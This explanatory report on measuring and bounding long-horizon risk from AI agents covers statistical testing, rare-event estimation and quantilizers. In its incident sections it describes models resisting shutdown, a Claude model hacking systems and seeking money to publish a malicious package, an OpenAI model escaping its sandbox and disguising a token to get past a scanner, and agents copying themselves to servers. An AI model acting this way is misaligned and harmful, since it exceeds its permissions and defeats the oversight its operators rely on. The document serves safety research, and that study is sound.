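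Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests that the models may have been confused about which instruction took priority. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told in advance that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, it complied immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. It complied every time once it was told that allowing the shutdown took priority over all its other instructions, even when it was also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, made no attempt to avoid shutdown under the same clarified instructions.

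BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, did a small independent replication. With Palisade's original instructions, o4-mini interfered with the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's larger experiment. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it never interfered in 100 runs. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained, but when Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording, it was less effective than Google DeepMind's own.

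The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that the test provides little evidence of a survival drive. A commenter objected that this misses the point of instrumental convergence. The commenter argued that the models did work out that being switched off would stop them from finishing their task, but that this reasoning was too weak to override an explicit instruction. One of the researchers replied that a model that protects itself to finish a particular task need not have a general tendency to protect itself. The commenter answered that survival is a convergent goal because the same reasoning applies to so many tasks.

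The commenter has the better account of what happened. The original instructions in the replication were to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". That is hard to call ambiguous, yet o4-mini resisted about one time in seven. But the researchers are right that a tendency is not a strong drive if it disappears when someone adds a sentence to the instructions. The result also fits Omohundro's definition, because he claimed only that such tendencies would appear unless someone counteracted them.

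This is reassuring only to the extent that instructions can cover everything. An instruction about shutdown wouldn't stop the server agent from secretly renting machines, and its owners can't write instructions for behaviours they haven't thought of. The models may also have detected that nothing was at stake. In 89 per cent of the runs with an advance warning where Gemini didn't comply at once, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

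### Does more training make it worse?

The commenter expected instrumental reasoning to grow stronger as developers train agents on longer tasks. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested a related idea on OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released copies from successive stages of its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempted problems in areas such as mathematics and programming and received a reward when a program confirmed that its answer was right.

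Each copy received the same 76 written scenarios, which invite the model to evade shutdown, copy itself, hack computers, or deceive people. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning of this kind. The share of answers that did was 25.0 per cent after the first stage of training, rose to 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8 per cent in the finished model.

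Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning, in an intermediate stage where the model learned to prefer some answers to others. That stage brought the share to 38.2 per cent. The further rise to the peak was six scenarios out of 76, which could easily be chance. The evidence for the later fall is stronger. Compared with the copy from the first stage, the finished model stopped giving instrumental answers in 13 scenarios and started in only three. The share also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

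The exact percentages are not very reliable. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The p-values, which measure how surprising the fall would be if training had no effect, are 0.015 and 0.03 in the paper's abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in its body. All are below the customary threshold of 0.05, so the mismatch doesn't overturn the result. The researchers also limited answers to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Reasoning models often write more than that before they answer, so some of the fall might come from answers that were cut off.

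Even with these problems, the study counts against the simple view that every step of reward training makes a model more inclined to seek power. It is much weaker evidence about agents that work for weeks. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model gains little from acquiring resources when its reward depends only on solving a mathematics or programming problem. Resources would help a model that had to run a business for a year. The study also measured what the model wrote about imaginary situations, and a model may describe a plan it would never carry out.

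### Resources that nobody offered

Outside such tests, agents have sought real resources without permission. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models were taking hacking tests that required them to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

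In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. So it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider, registered, and uploaded three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

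Mythos 5 looked for money without being told to, because money would help with the next step. Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted this. But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing any goal beyond completing the exercise, and none of them tried to hide what it had done.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this. The company changed its mind after rerunning parts of the incident with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly affected what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

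There are at least three ways to calculate how often this happens. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents, which involved seven runs, a rate of about one in 69 million. But the first stage of that search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, so most of the agents probably had no opportunity to attack anyone. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and it included six of the seven runs, a rate of about one in 23,500. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time.

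The three figures differ by a factor of more than 50 million because they measure different things. The first is close to the chance that a randomly chosen run goes wrong, and the last is the chance that a run goes wrong in a situation especially likely to make the model misbehave. To estimate the hazard for the server agent, the company would need to know how often the agent will meet such a situation, which depends more on the company's mistakes than on the agent.

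More persistent agents put themselves in such situations more often. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. A user told it to post its results only on Slack, an office messaging service, but the public instructions for the task said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

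OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of its work. When the company replayed earlier tasks with these safeguards, it caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It still missed some, including a case in which a machine the model had been using was gone. The model logged into its user's other machines and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. OpenAI rated this low in severity, but it is uncomfortably close to the behaviour that worries the server agent's owners.

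At least one agent has also spread copies of itself. According to the design company ZURB, an OpenAI agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face left copies on 11 servers, so shutting one down did not stop it.

### Rates in everyday work

Developers now publish some figures on how their models behave across large volumes of work. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports unwanted actions in less than 0.01 per cent of the model's monitored responses. The model took these actions to complete the user's task, and the monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

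An agent produces so many completions that even a rate of one in 10,000 can make an unwanted action likely. If the server agent needed one completion for each hourly decision and acted at exactly that rate, it would have a 98.7 per cent chance of doing something unwanted within five years. The true rate may be far lower, since the published figure is only an upper limit, and most of these actions would presumably be easy to put right.

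OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, compares Astra with the previous model on more than 54,000 simulated tasks like those OpenAI's staff assign. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour, which is a real improvement if the simulation resembles actual work. The company with the server agent would need a rate per hour of unsupervised operation, which neither this comparison nor Anthropic's figure provides.

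Counts from outside the developers are even harder to turn into rates. Fortune (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems and found 698 cases in which a system acted against its user's intentions or behaved deceptively or covertly. That is about one case per 260 transcripts, but the rate applies to ordinary use only if the transcripts are representative of it.

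METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against what their users wanted. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of its actions, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. The catalogue shows what agents do but not how often they do it, because it doesn't count the runs without incidents. Of its 24 cases from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

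### From this year's rate to the coming decades

Even if the company could measure its present agent's hazard exactly, it couldn't use the constant-hazard formula to extend that figure over several decades, because it would replace the agent many times. The differences between models in *Instrumental Choices* show how much this matters. If the company picked one of the ten models at random each year, it would have a 67 per cent chance of using one of the two Gemini models at least once in five years.

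Developers also fix faults once they know about them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues retested the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. Agents with no permitted route took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when reminded to report obstacles instead. Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully in about 30 per cent of simulations of the Mythos 5 incident and similar situations. This is much better than 80 per cent, but still alarming for a fault their developer knew about.

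The number of incidents can rise even as the rate per task falls. If people put the newer Claude models in such situations three times as often as they put Mythos 5 in them, there would be about an eighth more harmful acts. The same can happen over many generations of agents, even if each is half as likely as the last to go wrong on any task. If the number of tasks stays the same, the hazards have a finite sum, which may be small. If the number of tasks doubles with each generation, the expected number of incidents per generation stays the same, and over enough generations an incident becomes practically certain.

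Greater capability can also make the same misbehaviour harder to reverse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months. The assessment relied on the companies' cooperation, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

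In the earlier example of secret machines, the company had a 50 per cent chance each month of shutting them down, so they were running only about 2 per cent of the time. If a more capable agent reduced that chance to 5 per cent, the machines would run about 17 per cent of the time, even though the agent was no more inclined to rent them. If the chance fell to zero, the state would be absorbing. A test that measures only how often agents start to misbehave would miss this change.

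Tests may also differ from real use, and the difference could grow as models learn to recognise tests. Anthropic says its pre-release testing did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5 because it had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality. OpenAI also learned of its long-running model's failures only by using it. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentions much more often than its predecessor that it is being tested, and that Apollo Research, which evaluated the model before release, considered its own results less informative for that reason. In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of the 1,680 runs contained a clear sign that the model suspected a test, but a model can suspect one without writing it down.

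Present rates are therefore most useful for predicting behaviour over the next few months, for the same model with similar tasks and safeguards. They show that agents sometimes take money, access or computing power without permission when their task seems to require it. These tests and incidents include no known case of resource expansion without limit, or even of an agent that kept acquiring resources after it had what its task required. However, a count of zero is compatible with a wide range of hazard rates.

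## How can a behaviour never seen in testing be bounded?

A count of zero does limit the hazard, and the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose the company tests its server agent n times and the agent never rents a secret machine. If the chance of secret renting is p on every run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The company can reject any value of p that would make its clean record less than 5 per cent likely. At the borderline,

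e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05,

so np is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 2.996, and p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure is about 3/n. For the two models in *Instrumental Choices* that never took the shortcut in 168 runs, the bound is 1.8 per cent.

The 95 per cent measures how reliable the method is, not how likely this agent is to be safe. Whatever the true rate, a tester who follows the rule will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty.

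Ten thousand runs without a failure only bound the failure rate at 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the next million runs would include about 300 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure.

A clean record is also weak evidence about an equally long period in the future. If the server agent makes 43,800 hourly decisions in five years without incident, the upper bound still allows three expected failures in the next five years, and a 95 per cent chance of at least one. To bring that chance below 1 per cent, the company would need an incident-free record about 300 times as long as the period it wants to cover, or 1,500 years. Running 1,500 copies for a year would also work, but only if the copies faced independent situations. Suppose 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations repeated 100 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in the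 same situation. The company then has only 100 independent observations, and the bound is 3 per cent.

### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. If the failure rate is constant, a system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Someone testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, or about 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

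Programmers usually improve software by running it until it fails, fixing the fault and starting again, so Butler and Finelli asked whether they could predict a program's future reliability from its improvement so far. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on less than 0.08 per cent after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

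Combining several less reliable programs doesn't avoid the problem either. The benefit depends on the programs failing independently, as it does when one agent is split into three. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates, because that would again take an impractical amount of testing.

They found one exception, a slow system that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls to 1.32 years. The server agent makes only one decision an hour, so it is closer to this exception than to a flight computer. If a simulated decision took a minute and the company had 10,000 machines, it could run three billion of them in about seven months. For agents like this one, running enough tests may therefore be easier than making the simulated decisions resemble real ones.

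### Evidence from outside the tests

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a numerical safety requirement needs a rigorous demonstration that the system meets it, and that developers of the most critical software do not usually provide one. If enough testing is impossible, the demonstration has to draw on other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

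One simple way to include such evidence is to count it as b imaginary clean runs and add them to the n real ones. The bound then becomes about 3/(n + b). Suppose the server agent's engineers have inspected the bank's card block and consider it worth a million clean runs. The bound is then 3 in a million before any tests and 2.97 in a million after 10,000 clean tests.

Almost all of the assurance in this example comes from the inspection, so the bound depends on whether the inspection was worth a million clean runs. If it was worth only a thousand, the bound is 3 in 11,000, which is 92 times as high. Experience with such judgements is discouraging. In his talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) described the expensive analyses that support claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong". In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*,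 Littlewood concluded that the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest".

An earlier model's record can also count, discounted for the differences between the models. If the old agent had a million clean runs and the company counts each as a tenth of a run, they add 100,000 runs to 10,000 clean tests of the new agent, which gives a bound of 3 in 110,000.

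Earlier evidence can also make a clean record suspicious. If the old agent secretly rented machines in one of every thousand runs and nothing relevant had changed, the new one would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing all 10,000 tests. The developers may have fixed the fault, or the tests may lack whatever used to trigger it, and the company can't tell which from the count alone.

### Making the rare event common

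In ordinary testing, almost no runs produce the rare behaviour. Importance sampling instead draws samples from an altered model in which the behaviour is common, then corrects the results for the alteration.

Suppose the server agent receives a message about rising traffic, and its reply could ask one of two cloud providers for an unapproved account. It asks provider A with probability 1 in 100,000 and provider B with probability 9 in 100,000, so the true probability that it requests an unapproved account is 1 in 10,000. For simplicity, suppose each request has only one possible wording. The tester doesn't know in advance which replies to look for, but can calculate the probability of any given reply because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The method has four steps.

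1. Alter a copy of the agent so that the event is common. Say the copy asks provider A in 5 per cent of its replies and provider B in 45 per cent.
2. Draw 100 replies from the copy. On average, 5 will ask provider A, 45 will ask provider B and 50 will ask neither.
3. Give each reply that contains the event a weight, which is its probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the copy. Here the weight is 1/5,000 for both providers. Replies without the event count as zero.
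4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of replies. Fifty weights of 1/5,000 add up to 1/100, and dividing by 100 gives 1 in 10,000, which is the right answer.

With 100 replies from the original agent, the tester would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing at all.

This copy is ideal because it makes both requests more likely by the same factor. Suppose instead that the copy asks provider A in half of its replies and provider B in only 0.09 per cent. The weights are then 1/50,000 for A and 1/10 for B. About 91 per cent of the time, a sample of 100 replies will contain no request to B, and the estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. Most of the remaining samples will contain one request to B, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every one is badly wrong. The tester would have no warning,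 because fifty requests to provider A look like plenty of evidence.

### From one in 10,000 to one in a billion

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to requests that language models ought to refuse. They first showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 such requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

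Angell and colleagues sampled from altered copies of the model and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples. This check is rough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000, because an event that rare has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in those samples. They also left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer.

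In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), both very small by current standards. To check their estimates, they needed events whose true probabilities they could calculate another way. Most of these events were harmless, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens.

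Each altered copy was trained to raise a quantity related to the event, such as the average probability of that token, which did not require having seen the event beforehand. Training took 38,400 sampled texts. For events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million on the smaller model, 128 more texts were typically enough to bring 95 per cent of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. The same total number of ordinary runs without a failure would give an upper bound of only about 1 in 13,000.

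A factor of 15 is enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. But the method did less well on more complicated events. When the event was three particular words appearing in any order, the method cut computing time by at most a factor of 11, including training. For the most common of these events, it was much slower than ordinary sampling. Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights they observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths", which is the problem with provider B.

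A method that finds no examples of an event estimates its probability as zero, the same result it would give if the event were impossible. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for unusual texts by repeatedly rewriting the end of an existing one. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, it worked for moderately rare ones but found no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

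Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the best method can depend on which errors are worse. Their own method usually performed best on small models when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. The server company would probably prefer the older method, because an estimate ten times too high might lead to some unnecessary audits, while with one ten times too low it could lose control of its machines.

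### Reaching a rare event in stages

Testers can also break a rare event into stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has been reached. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the sixth stage has a probability of one in a million. Each round of testing starts from runs that reached the previous stage, so the tester never has to wait for anything rarer than a one-in-ten event.

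Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this approach in RARETRAP, a system they describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They looked for prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and raised the required length or repetitiveness at each stage. They estimated the probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. Because they needed only to send prompts and read replies, they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models. The kind of importance sampling that Angell and colleagues use, by contrast, requires access to the model's internals.

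RARETRAP builds its prompts from random combinations of tokens, which are not what users type. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their probabilities as "controlled reference measures" rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. The method also needs an event that comes in degrees, such as an answer being too long, so it can't be applied to the server agent opening a secret account, which either happens or doesn't. The company could instead measure how much the agent overspends, but this would help only if small overspending tends to come before large overspending.

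### What a "sound" bound guarantees

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds that are certain to hold, not just 95 per cent reliable. These are *lower* bounds, which prove that the chance of a harmful answer is at least a given number. They do not guarantee that a model is safe, although the title may suggest otherwise.

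A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching a branch is the product of the probabilities of the tokens along the way. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful answers, using patterns in the model's internal activity as a guide. They define harm so that an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. When they find a harmful beginning, they can therefore add the probability of the whole branch to their total for harmful answers.

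For example, if they find two separate harmful branches with probabilities of 3 in ten million and 1 in ten million, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 4 in ten million, whatever the rest of the tree contains. If the guide is poor, they will miss harmful branches and get a lower bound than they could have, but the bound is still "sound", which here means only that it is true.

The same trick does not produce an upper bound, because an answer that begins harmlessly can still become harmful. For the upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues use ordinary sampling and a standard confidence interval, whose upper limit is about 3.7/n after n clean runs. (This is higher than 3/n because the interval splits its 5 per cent allowance for error between an upper and a lower limit.) In one experiment with a budget of only 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers. The upper bound was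 26 per cent and the guaranteed minimum was about 2 in 100 trillion.

A guaranteed minimum probability is still valuable, because people who argue from the fact that a behaviour cannot be ruled out usually don't have one. If the chance of a harmful reply is at least 4 in ten million, a model that answers the same prompt a million times has at least a 33 per cent chance of giving one or more harmful replies. With a minimum of 2 in 100 trillion, it would take about 30 trillion answers to guarantee a 50 per cent chance of one. Each guarantee covers one prompt, one model with fixed settings and one definition of harm, which in most of the experiments was a list of forbidden words.

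### Extrapolating from the worst cases

An agent will meet many prompts that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extrapolates from the worst prompts in a small test to the worst that a model is likely to meet in use. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of floods worse than any on record. Jones and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models.

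Suppose a tester has estimated the chance of a harmful reply for each of 1,000 prompts. The highest chance in a typical group of ten prompts is one in a billion. In a group of 100 it is one in 100 million, and among all 1,000 it is one in ten million. If the highest chance keeps growing tenfold whenever the number of prompts does, it will be about one in 10,000 among a million prompts. The tester can make this forecast without seeing a harmful reply, because it uses estimated probabilities instead of counts of harmful replies. But the forecast fails if the trend changes between a thousand prompts and a million.

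Jones and colleagues needed a probability for every test prompt, and estimating these by sampling would have taken a lot of computation. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's team instead used the probability of one harmful answer that the team had written by hand. A model that rarely gives that exact answer might give other harmful answers more often, so Angell and colleagues replaced that probability with their own estimates from importance sampling.

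They tested the combination on 7,725 prompts, made by rewording each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. Estimates for 30 per cent of the prompts predicted the worst cases among the other 70 per cent well. This test was fairly easy, because it extrapolated from about 2,300 prompts to 5,400 and the random split put rewordings of almost every request in both groups. A company might need to extrapolate from thousands of prompts to billions, including some on subjects its tests never covered.

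Two prompts that look the same to a person can carry very different risks. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings of that request, it was 19 per cent. None of the rewordings was an attempt to trick the model. Such differences make it hard to judge whether a set of tests resembles later use.

### Simulating a release

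The surest way to get realistic prompts is to take them from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The rate of each kind in the simulation was the forecast for the new model. After the release, they graded real conversations the same way to check the forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

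When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time across all 20 kinds. For these changes in the kinds that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulations were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

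The largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers calculated that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

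For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than the simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a company most needs a forecast.

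When a kind of misbehaviour never appeared, Williams and colleagues gave it a rate above zero for most of their comparisons by adding half a case to the count. With no cases in 100,000 replies, this gives a rate of about 1 in 200,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound six times as high, about 1 in 33,000. The lower figure is a reasonable guess at the rate, but a company that treated it as an upper limit would be too confident.

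Simulations are still unlikely to catch very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and then correct for the bias, which would be importance sampling applied to the inputs.

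Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on other systems, and a test of whether an unreleased agent would damage real servers can't give it access to them. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. When a third model compared a real final turn with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated turn for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent. This is impressive, but it covers one turn at a time and not months of work in which every action changes what happens next.

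### What a long horizon breaks

All of these methods require someone to specify the event, keep the model fixed and test it on inputs like those it will receive later. A company can nearly meet these conditions for an agent that will run for a week, but each condition becomes harder to meet over several years.

Even over a week, testers may fail to specify an event because nobody has thought of it. Williams and colleagues reduce this problem by having an automated auditor look for new kinds of misbehaviour. They found that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of the first model that did it. This is encouraging, but it is only one case and involves a fairly common behaviour. A long horizon adds events that no single reply reveals. Suppose the server agent rents one extra machine every month, each time with a plausible reason. After five years it has sixty machines it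 doesn't need, but a grader who reads one reply at a time may never see anything wrong.

The company could instead define the event over the whole five years, for example as renting more than fifty unnecessary machines. Each test would then have to simulate 43,800 decisions in order, in a world that responds realistically to all of them. Importance sampling also becomes much less stable over such long runs, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the altered copy makes each token 1 per cent less likely than the original does, the weight is about 1.6 after 50 tokens, the length of the longest texts that Yang and colleagues used. After 10,000 tokens, it is more than 10⁴³. In practice, some ratios are above one and some below, so they partly cancel, but small differences can still accumulate far more than they would in a short text.

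The model does not stay fixed, as the bound requires, when the company replaces its agent. If the company installs a new agent every year and counts only that agent's own record, the record never exceeds 8,760 decisions. Even after a year without a failure, the bound from the rule of three would be consistent with a chance of failure of up to 95 per cent over another year like it.

An agent with a memory can also change without being replaced. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure varies over a mission, testers have to put the system into the state it would be in at each point and test it there. They thought this was unrealistic, since even a constant chance of failure was too hard to measure. To test the server agent as it will be in its fourth year, the company would need the notes, accounts and unfinished jobs the agent will have accumulated by then.

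Inputs can change within weeks. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of most kinds of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in the first week of a release may not hold in the tenth week.

A small share of unfamiliar situations can matter more than any number of tests. Let u be the share of the agent's future decisions that will arise in situations unlike any in its tests. Clean tests are no direct evidence about those decisions, so a cautious bound has to assume the worst about them, and the bound on the average chance of failure per decision becomes about

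3/n + u.

If u is 1 in 10,000, this bound stays at or above 1 in 10,000 even after three billion clean tests. The company may have good reasons to expect the agent to behave well in unfamiliar situations too, but they have to come from knowledge of how the agent generalises, not from more tests of familiar situations.

The value of u is likely to rise over a longer horizon, because banks change their systems, new providers appear and other companies' agents start sending messages. If it started at zero and rose by 0.01 percentage points a month, it would reach 0.6 per cent after five years. By then, the server agent would be making about one decision a week in a situation nobody had tested.

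## Can the risk be limited for an unlimited time?

Testing estimates a hazard but does not reduce it. The company could reduce the risk by giving the agent less time, making each decision safer, or making sure that people can undo whatever the agent does. Most such methods limit the risk only for a set number of decisions. A few limit it however long the agent runs, but only if their assumptions stay true for that whole time.

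### End dates and fresh starts

An end date can apply to the agent or to its goal. Retiring the server agent on 31 December is not enough if its goal extends past that date, because the agent then has a reason to acquire machines that will outlast it. If the goal also ends on 31 December, the agent has no such reason, although it could still do permanent damage before then.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes myopic training, a way to train agents not to look far ahead. Developers never adjust the agent in response to outcomes beyond a fixed time limit. If the limit is one day, training doesn't reward the agent for secret machines that become useful only after six months. A naive version could produce agents that can't plan, making them useless for many jobs. Developers can instead combine the short limit with an overseer's approval of each step. The agent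 can then carry out long plans, but only if their steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

Companies could also regularly shut an agent down and restart it from a clean copy. This helps only if the hazard grows with running time. The table gives the chance of at least one failure in five years for three invented hazards, where k is the number of months since the last start.

| Hazard in month k | No restarts | Restart every month |
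|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Rising: 0.01% × k | 17% | 0.6% |
| Falling: 1% / k | 4.6% | 45% |

If an agent forgets its instructions over a long conversation, as GPT-5.5 did, its hazard rises over time, so restarting it often and restating the rule would probably help. The hazard falls for an agent that learns from experience which actions to avoid, and restarting that agent erases what it has learned.

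Re-approval can reduce even a constant hazard if the reviewers learn something. The earlier agent had a 10 per cent chance of being the dangerous kind, with a hazard of 1 per cent a year, and therefore a 10 per cent chance of ever doing harm. If a yearly review has a 50 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous agent, and the company then replaces it with a harmless one, the chance of harm falls to about 0.2 per cent. If the reviewers approve every agent, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

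### Choosing among ordinary actions

An agent that always takes the action with the best expected result may choose something no person would consider. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the AI risk institute MIRI, describes an alternative called a "quantilizer", which Jessica Taylor presented in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the best fraction q.

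Suppose the company's engineers, in the server agent's place, might make any of a million equally likely decisions, one of which is to rent secret machines. If q is 1 per cent, the agent picks at random from the 10,000 decisions with the highest expected uptime. Secret renting may well be among them, in which case the agent chooses it with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In general, if harmful actions have a total probability of p under the ordinary distribution, the quantilizer takes one with a probability of at most p/q.

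This limit applies to each decision. The server agent makes 10,000 decisions in about 14 months, by which time the limits add up to 1 and guarantee nothing. If every decision carried the maximum risk and the risks were independent, the chance of harm by then would be 63 per cent. To keep the total below 10 per cent for all 43,800 decisions in five years, q would have to be about 44 per cent, which would make the agent only modestly better than the engineers. Even an agent that imitated the engineers exactly would not keep the risk limited over unlimited time, because their one-in-a-million chance of harm per decision also accumulates.

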